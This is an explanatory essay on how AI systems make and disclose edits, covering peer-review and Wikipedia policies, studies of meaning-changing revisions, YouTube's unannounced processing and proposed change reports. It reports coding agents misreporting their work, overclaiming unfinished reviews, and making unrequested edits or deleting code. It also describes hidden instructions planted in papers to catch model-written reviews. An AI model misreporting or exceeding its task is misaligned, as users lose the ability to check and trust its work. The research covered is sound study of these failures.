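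ICML's 2026 rules place reviewers under one of two policies. According to ICML's *LLM Policy*, Policy A bans language models at every stage of reviewing, except for inadvertent use in tools such as search engines and spelling or grammar checkers. Policy B lets reviewers use a model to understand the paper and polish the review. In *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience*, leimao adds that even under Policy B a reviewer may not ask a model for a paper's strengths and weaknesses, key points or an outline. A model may therefore polish every sentence, but the reviewer must judge the paper. This suits peer review well, because authors need expert judgement more than polished prose.

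ICML reviewers chose a policy on LLM use, and authors could require Policy A for their papers. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that 506 reviewers broke the rules they had agreed to. They were reviewing in return for having their own papers considered, and the conference rejected 497 of those papers, about 2 per cent of all submissions, without review. The rejections also affected any co-authors.

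According to leimao, the organisers found them through instructions placed in the papers, not through writing style. The instructions were machine-readable and told a language model to include particular phrases in its review, and people then checked each flagged review by hand. The phrases are much firmer evidence than a detector's score, because an honest reviewer is unlikely to produce them by chance. They show that a model processed the paper, but not whether a chatbot corrected the grammar of a review that someone wrote alone, so Policy A depends on trust in that case.

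English Wikipedia goes furthest in restricting AI-assisted writing. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that its volunteers had previously barred AI only from writing new articles from scratch. On 20 March 2026 they voted 40 to 2 to ban it from rewriting existing articles too, according to Information Age's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles*. Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quotes the two exceptions: editors may use a model to translate articles from other languages and to suggest "basic copyedits to their own writing", which they must review. The model must not add any content of its own.

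Read literally, Wikipedia's exception for copyediting doesn't cover a paragraph that somebody else wrote, so an editor who uses a chatbot to fix the commas in an old article breaks the rule. Wikipedia says it worries that models go beyond the request and change the meaning, so that the cited sources no longer support the text. This is a particular danger on a site where readers are supposed to be able to check each claim against a source. It also explains why Wikipedia doesn't allow a full rewrite even after human review, although in the EU a newspaper can publish a rewritten article without a label if an editor has properly reviewed it.

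The rule can be hard to enforce. heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist* notes Wikipedia's own warning that some people write in a style similar to a language model's. Unlike a teacher judging an essay, a volunteer who suspects an AI rewrite can see every earlier version of the article. The volunteer can compare the versions, check the new sentences against the cited sources, and remove whatever the sources don't support, without first proving that AI wrote it.

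## How AI systems disclose the edits they make themselves

A chatbot asked to correct a letter often returns only the finished version, without a record of changes like Wikipedia's page history. The user may send the letter without noticing that a sentence now means something else. Labelling rules assume that whoever publishes an edited file knows what the edit was. This is true only if the AI system kept to the request or reported what else it changed.

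### Proofreading that changes the meaning

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) used 86 essays on self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT. Each essay came with an expert's comments and the student's own revision. The researchers gave the first drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with instructions that ranged from expanding the essay to correcting only its grammar. They then embedded every version and measured its distance from the first draft.

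The models' revisions changed the essays more than the students' revisions did, and mostly in the same direction, while the students' changes went in many different directions. This was true even when the prompt asked for minimal edits, after which the essays contained 40 to 87 per cent more adjectives and 31 to 56 per cent fewer pronouns.

One student argued that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" of self-driving cars and that perhaps America was not ready for them. Claude Haiku, told to correct the grammar, changed the first claim to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and deleted "perhaps". The new premise reverses the student's and no longer supports the conclusion.

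The expert's comments also dealt with the argument, so the models had some reason to change more than punctuation. However, the models changed the emotional tone of the essays even more when they edited without the comments. All three models were small and cheap, and comparing embeddings measures how much a text changed overall, not how many of its conclusions changed.

A cautious user might ask a second model to check an AI's edits. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, tested this on texts about 80 topics, changing how certain, frequent or precise one claim was in each text, such as by turning "may" into "does". Four models judged each change on its own and again inside a broader rewrite that contained the identical altered sentence. They wrongly approved the change 23 to 60 percentage points more often when it was inside the rewrite.

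A short checklist of the text's commitments reduced these wrong approvals by 24 to 76 points. Only three of the comparisons met the standards that Kaliutau had set in advance for coverage and controls, so the exact size of the reduction is uncertain, but wrong approvals fell for all four models. People probably have similar trouble finding one altered claim on a page where every sentence is new.

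### Twenty edits to the same document

Errors also build up when a model maintains a document over time. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured this with pairs of tasks in which the second undoes the first. A model might split an accounting ledger into one file per type of expense and then, in a new session, merge the files back in date order. If it makes no mistakes, the result matches the original ledger. The researchers ran ten such round trips, or 20 edits, on real documents from 52 fields, including recipes, subtitles and sheet music.

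Software written for each field then scored the result. For a recipe, changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowered the score by many points, while reordering the ingredients did not lower it. The table shows the average score out of 100 for four of the 19 models.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
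| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

Most of the damage came from a few severe errors, which the models did not point out. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, scored at least 98 in only 11 of the 52 fields. Tools for reading and writing files and running code did not help, and GPT-5.4 scored 68.3 with them. However, Laban and colleagues used a basic set-up, and newer models may do better. The tasks were also much harder than proofreading, since each one required reorganising a whole document, with unrelated files supplied as a distraction. Still, a user who found the ledger nearly perfect after the first round trip would have had little warning of its state after the tenth.

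Some unrequested edits come from the wording of the request. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), AI coding agents, which edit software largely on their own, had to review and fix five code changes that were already correct. In 25 attempts each, Claude Haiku 4.5 edited the code needlessly 16 times and Sonnet 5.5 did so every time. Fable 5.1 made needless edits in 20 attempts and deleted the new feature in the other five. When the agents first received results from an automatic checker that had found nothing to fix, they left the code alone every time. A chatbot told to "improve" a good letter may do the same, because the request implies that something is wrong.

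### Faces that change along with the hair

Image models make unrequested changes too. Nair, Pandit and Kerner (2026), in *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing*, gave six models celebrity photographs and four instructions in a row, such as adding glasses or changing the hair colour. Across about a million images, the models made on average one unrequested change for every four instructions. Several models turned the hair brown when the instruction was only to cut it into a bob.

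A face recognition program also compared each picture with other photographs of the same celebrity. For most models, the similarity score was on average 22 to 32 per cent lower across the four edits than for the original photograph. Instructions to turn the head usually lowered the score most, perhaps partly because turned faces are harder for the program to match. Hair edits usually lowered it least, but still by at least about 17 per cent.

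Google's Nano Banana made about 14 unrequested changes per 100 instructions on one collection of photographs and 19 on the other, while Flux-Dev made 64 and 68. All the models made more of these changes to men, especially dark-skinned men, and in most cases to older faces. The darker-skinned group included only 31 people. Another AI model counted the changes and agreed with human annotators about 80 per cent of the time. The count covered only hair, beards, glasses, hats and head position, so it would not have included a narrower nose.

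The consequences are more serious in medicine. *When the Edit Changes the Patient* (2026) tested three methods for editing retinal images and found that even minor edits could remove much of what identifies the patient. When one method was used on its strongest setting, people comparing the images more often thought they showed different eyes than the same eye. With the other two methods, people did about as well as with pairs of real images. The edited images looked realistic, so a realistic appearance doesn't show that the eye is still the patient's.

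### Do the summaries match the work?

Coding agents provide the best evidence on this question, because they routinely describe their edits and anyone can compare the description with the code. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) examined 23,247 pull requests, which are proposed changes to software, submitted with a description for reviewers. In 1.7 per cent, the description clearly did not match the code. The rate was 8.7 per cent for GitHub Copilot and 0.4 per cent for Devin.

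The team also classified 432 descriptions that were wholly or partly wrong. Of these, 45 per cent listed changes the agent had not made, and 22 per cent left out significant changes. Omissions are worse for a reviewer, who has no clue in the text about where to look. Project maintainers accepted only 28 per cent of the clearly mismatched requests, compared with 80 per cent of the others, so they probably noticed many of the problems or found other faults in the code.

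The overall rate is probably too low because the formula Gong and colleagues used missed nearly half of the mismatches that people had found in a sample of 600. The formula checked, for instance, whether the agent had edited test files when the description mentioned tests. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) is more reassuring, since it found that agents' descriptions were generally close in meaning to their code changes. But such a description can still omit an important deletion.

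Studies of longer tasks are less favourable. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) analysed 5,851 real sessions between developers and agents and found that the agents' reports covered only a small share of what they had done. When an agent departed from its plan, its report tended to resemble the plan more than the work. Summaries are therefore least reliable when something unexpected has happened, which is when users most need them.

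*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested whether agents read everything they were supposed to review. In 67.9 per cent of runs, the agent left at least one required file completely unread. Depending on the model, 59 to 96 per cent of the reports on these incomplete runs were misleading, because they described the review as complete or did not mention the gap. These results are a reason to be cautious about an AI editor's claim such as "I checked the whole document and changed nothing else".

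According to *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), an agent often does something real and then reports a broader result than its action established. One agent cut a code checker's output down to a line that gave the number of files checked, 236, but not whether they passed. The paper recommends that reports include their evidence and list any outstanding checks separately.

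*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) found that 10.3 per cent of the failures users reported involved an agent misreporting its own actions. One user discovered that an agent had not made the promised update to one of 15 files. The study covers only reported failures, so the figure does not show how often agents misreport in general.

A small change to an AI agent's instructions can improve its reporting. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), agents worked on projects whose instruction files contradicted the existing code. OpenAI's Codex CLI rewrote working code to match the outdated file in 20 of 80 runs, removing a median of 198 lines, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20. After the researchers added one sentence to the instructions, Codex CLI rewrote no existing code. Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code also reported the conflicts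 they found in all 160 runs with that sentence.

### YouTube's unannounced clean-up

Somebody had asked for the edits in all these experiments, but in 2025 people who had posted short videos on YouTube found edits they had not requested. The musician Rick Beato noticed that a clip of his interview with Pearl Jam guitarist Mike McCready looked as if someone had put it through a filter, according to TechRadar's *YouTube admits it’s been enhancing videos behind the scenes with machine learning*. He made a video about it, and other creators posted similar examples. PPC Land's *YouTube secretly uses AI to enhance videos without creator consent* traces complaints to June 2025 and dates YouTube's acknowledgement to 20 August.

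Rene Ritchie, who handles YouTube's relations with creators, described an experiment on some Shorts to "unblur, denoise and improve clarity", and compared it to the processing on a modern smartphone. PetaPixel's *YouTube is Secretly Editing Users’ Videos Without Their Consent* (2025) reports that YouTube did not answer the BBC's questions about whether creators could turn the processing off. After further criticism, Ritchie announced that the company was building an opt-out.

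YouTube said it had used "traditional machine learning", not generative AI. Tubefilter's *YouTube gets caught using “machine learning” to tweak creators’ Shorts* quotes a technologist who thought this wording was meant to obscure the use of AI. The distinction has some technical basis, because a conventional filter doesn't have to invent detail. The EU's list of exempt edits would probably cover such a clean-up anyway.

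The creators objected mainly to YouTube changing their videos after they had approved them, rather than to the technique. The smartphone comparison doesn't fit, because a phone processes a picture before its owner decides to publish it. YouTube made its changes after that decision, so viewers who thought a face looked artificial could reasonably blame the creator. Koskie (2025), in *YouTube’s AI editing scandal reveals how reality can be manipulated*, points out that neither the creators nor the viewers knew about the edits. He compares them with the airbrushing of magazine photographs, but a magazine knows what it has changed. YouTube could have solved most of the problem with a sentence on the upload page and a preview of the processed video.

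Some image generators edit the user's prompt. When OpenAI opened DALL·E 3 to developers in 2023, a language model rewrote each prompt before the image model used it, partly for safety and partly to add detail. Developers could not turn this off, but the interface returned the rewritten prompt with the picture. If somebody asked for a doctor at a desk and got an elderly man in a white coat, the returned text could show whether the rewrite had added his age and sex. This text is more reliable than a summary an agent writes afterwards because it is the exact prompt the image model received. However, developers decided whether users saw it.

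### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 version) sets out how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes it as a formal framework. The *Model Spec* states that the company's released models do not yet follow it fully.

When a user asks for a translation or a change of format, OpenAI's rule is that the model "should not change any aspects of the text" beyond the request. Its example is a short, buggy program meant to find the smallest number in a list. The user asks only for type labels, which state what kind of data each variable holds. In a chat, the model should add the labels, leave the bug alone, point out the one value it had to adjust and mention that the code may be faulty.

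The ideal answer is different when other software will use the output. If a developer asks for the modified code and nothing else, the model should return it without comment, even if it contains a bug, because an extra sentence could break the program that receives the code. But under the same rule, a model that shortens an approved news article, as in the stroke drug example, need not report a changed claim. The newspaper would learn of the change only if its own software compared the two versions.

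Under another rule, on honesty, models should volunteer "anything a reasonable user might find surprising or consequential" about their actions. The rule treats deliberately withholding important information as lying by omission. If there are many side effects, the model should summarise the main ones first and provide a fuller record on request. A developer or user can override this rule with an explicit instruction.

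These passages cover edits a model deliberately leaves out of its report better than edits it doesn't notice. A model that changes "may" to "does" without detecting the change can't report it, and neither rule requires the model to compare its output with the original before reporting. The editing rule also refers only to text. Neither passage specifies what a model should report when it invents an eye while sharpening a photograph, although a reasonable user would surely consider that important.

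The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 covers this subject in its guidance on refusals. Claude may help with only part of a task, but it is dishonest for Claude to deliver a deliberately weaker result while presenting it as full help. A model that disapproved of an angry letter and quietly toned it down would break that rule. The rule doesn't cover accidental changes, so those need a separate check.

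### Four ways to report an edit

An AI system can disclose its edits to a text with tracked changes, which show every insertion and deletion, or with a summary of a sentence or two. In a picture or recording, it can mark the region it changed, as Content Credentials allow. It can also warn that some of the detail may be invented.

| Form | Accuracy | Effort for the reader | After copying |
|---|---|---|---|
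| Tracked changes | Exact, if software compares the two versions | Low for a few corrections, very high for a rewrite | Usually lost when someone pastes the text elsewhere |
| Short summary | Doubtful, if the model writes it from memory | Low | Stays behind in the chat |
| Marked region | Exact about the place, but not about what the edit means | Low | Lost if a platform deletes the file's record |
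| Note of doubt | Can be right even if nobody knows which details are wrong | Low | Survives a screenshot if it is part of the picture |

Tracked changes are the most trustworthy form of disclosure because ordinary software can produce them without relying on the model's account of what it did. They work well for a letter with 20 corrections. After a complete rewrite, almost every word is marked, and the reader, like Kaliutau's judges, has to look for one altered claim among many harmless changes. A checklist is more useful in that case. Software or a second model can list the original's names, dates, amounts and words such as "may" and "always", then show which of them changed.

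When an AI image editor rebuilds the whole picture, it is hard to identify the edited region by comparing the result with the original, because tiny differences appear everywhere. The editor can solve this by pasting the original pixels back outside the selected area. This makes the marked region exact and prevents the model from changing anything outside it, which is better than reporting the change afterwards. A program that corrects text can do the same by accepting only changes it can classify as spelling, punctuation or grammar.

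These reports inform the person who asked for the edit and are not public labels. That person may or may not then have to add one. For example, a newspaper can't decide whether a photograph needs a label under EU law if its software didn't disclose that it had generated a face.

### Notes that nobody reads

The main objection to reporting every change is that people will stop reading the reports. An office that sends 50 letters a day with 21 corrections each would receive 1,050 notes, nearly all about commas, and a note about a change to the word "may" would look like the rest. OpenAI similarly warns that too many requests for permission "could habituate the user to automatically confirming all requests". *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* cites research in which people paid less attention to an agent's output as the task went on, and developers relied on summaries and spot checks.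 Meta's users hardly ever acted on its "AI info" label.

The objection is convincing against a separate note for each comma or dust spot, but weaker against a single line that counts the routine corrections and a separate warning when the meaning may have changed. Spellcheckers already correct many errors without an announcement, and few people seem to mind. Deciding which changes are routine is difficult, and models do it poorly when the whole text is new. A careful program would therefore treat any change to a number, a name, a negation or a word expressing doubt as important, even if this produces some unnecessary warnings.

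If the program warns users only about important changes, they will assume there were none when they see no warning. The program should therefore state what it compared, so that users know, for instance, that it checked the dates but not the tone.

### A 500-word letter

A tenant writes 500 words to a landlord about mould and asks a chatbot to correct the grammar. The model returns the letter with 23 changes. The program compares the two versions and classifies 21 of the changes as corrections of spelling, punctuation or grammar. Of the other two, one changes "The leak may have caused the mould" to "The leak caused the mould", and the other deletes the sentence "A plumber did come once, in May".

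The tenant asked for neither of these, so the program restores both sentences and shows this note, with a link to the tracked changes:

> I corrected 21 errors in spelling, punctuation and grammar. I kept every sentence. Names, dates, amounts and words such as "may" match your original.

Software can verify every part of this note. It takes about ten seconds to read, and the tenant can ignore it without much risk, because the program has already undone the changes that mattered. The landlord doesn't need to see it.

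If the tenant asks for a full rewrite instead, the program cannot restore the old sentences, because they no longer fit. The note has to do more:

> I rewrote the whole letter, and two changes are worth checking. You wrote that the leak "may have caused" the mould, but I wrote that it did. I also left out the plumber's visit in May.

Without the second point, the tenant might send a letter suggesting that the landlord had never responded, and would have to answer for it if the dispute went to court. The program could still miss a subtler change, such as a polite request that now reads like a threat, so the note shouldn't say in general that the meaning is the same.

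### A sharpened photograph

A user asks an AI editor to sharpen a street photograph of 3,000 by 2,000 pixels. A blurred man in the background has a face 120 pixels wide and 150 high, or 0.3 per cent of the picture. The model sharpens the buildings and gives the man clear eyes and a moustache. As with any generative sharpening, a different face could have matched the same blur.

The simplest solution is to sharpen the buildings and leave the face blurred unless the user asks for it. If the user does, the editor can outline the face on the screen and show this text beside it:

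> AI generated the details of this face. The camera did not record them, and the real person may look different. Do not use this picture to identify anyone.

This note can be accurate even if the editor doesn't know whether the moustache is real. A button that switches between the two versions would make the point faster than the text, because the user would see a grey smear become a moustache.

The saved file needs its own disclosure, because the picture may reach people who have never seen the editor. The editor can record the face's position in the Content Credentials and include a thumbnail of the original, but many platforms delete that record. A small caption inside the picture, such as "Face reconstructed by AI", survives uploads and screenshots. Anyone can crop it out, though a user who does so at least knows that the face is invented. Many users would dislike a caption on a holiday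 photograph, so it makes sense to include it by default for a reconstructed face and omit it for sharpened brickwork.
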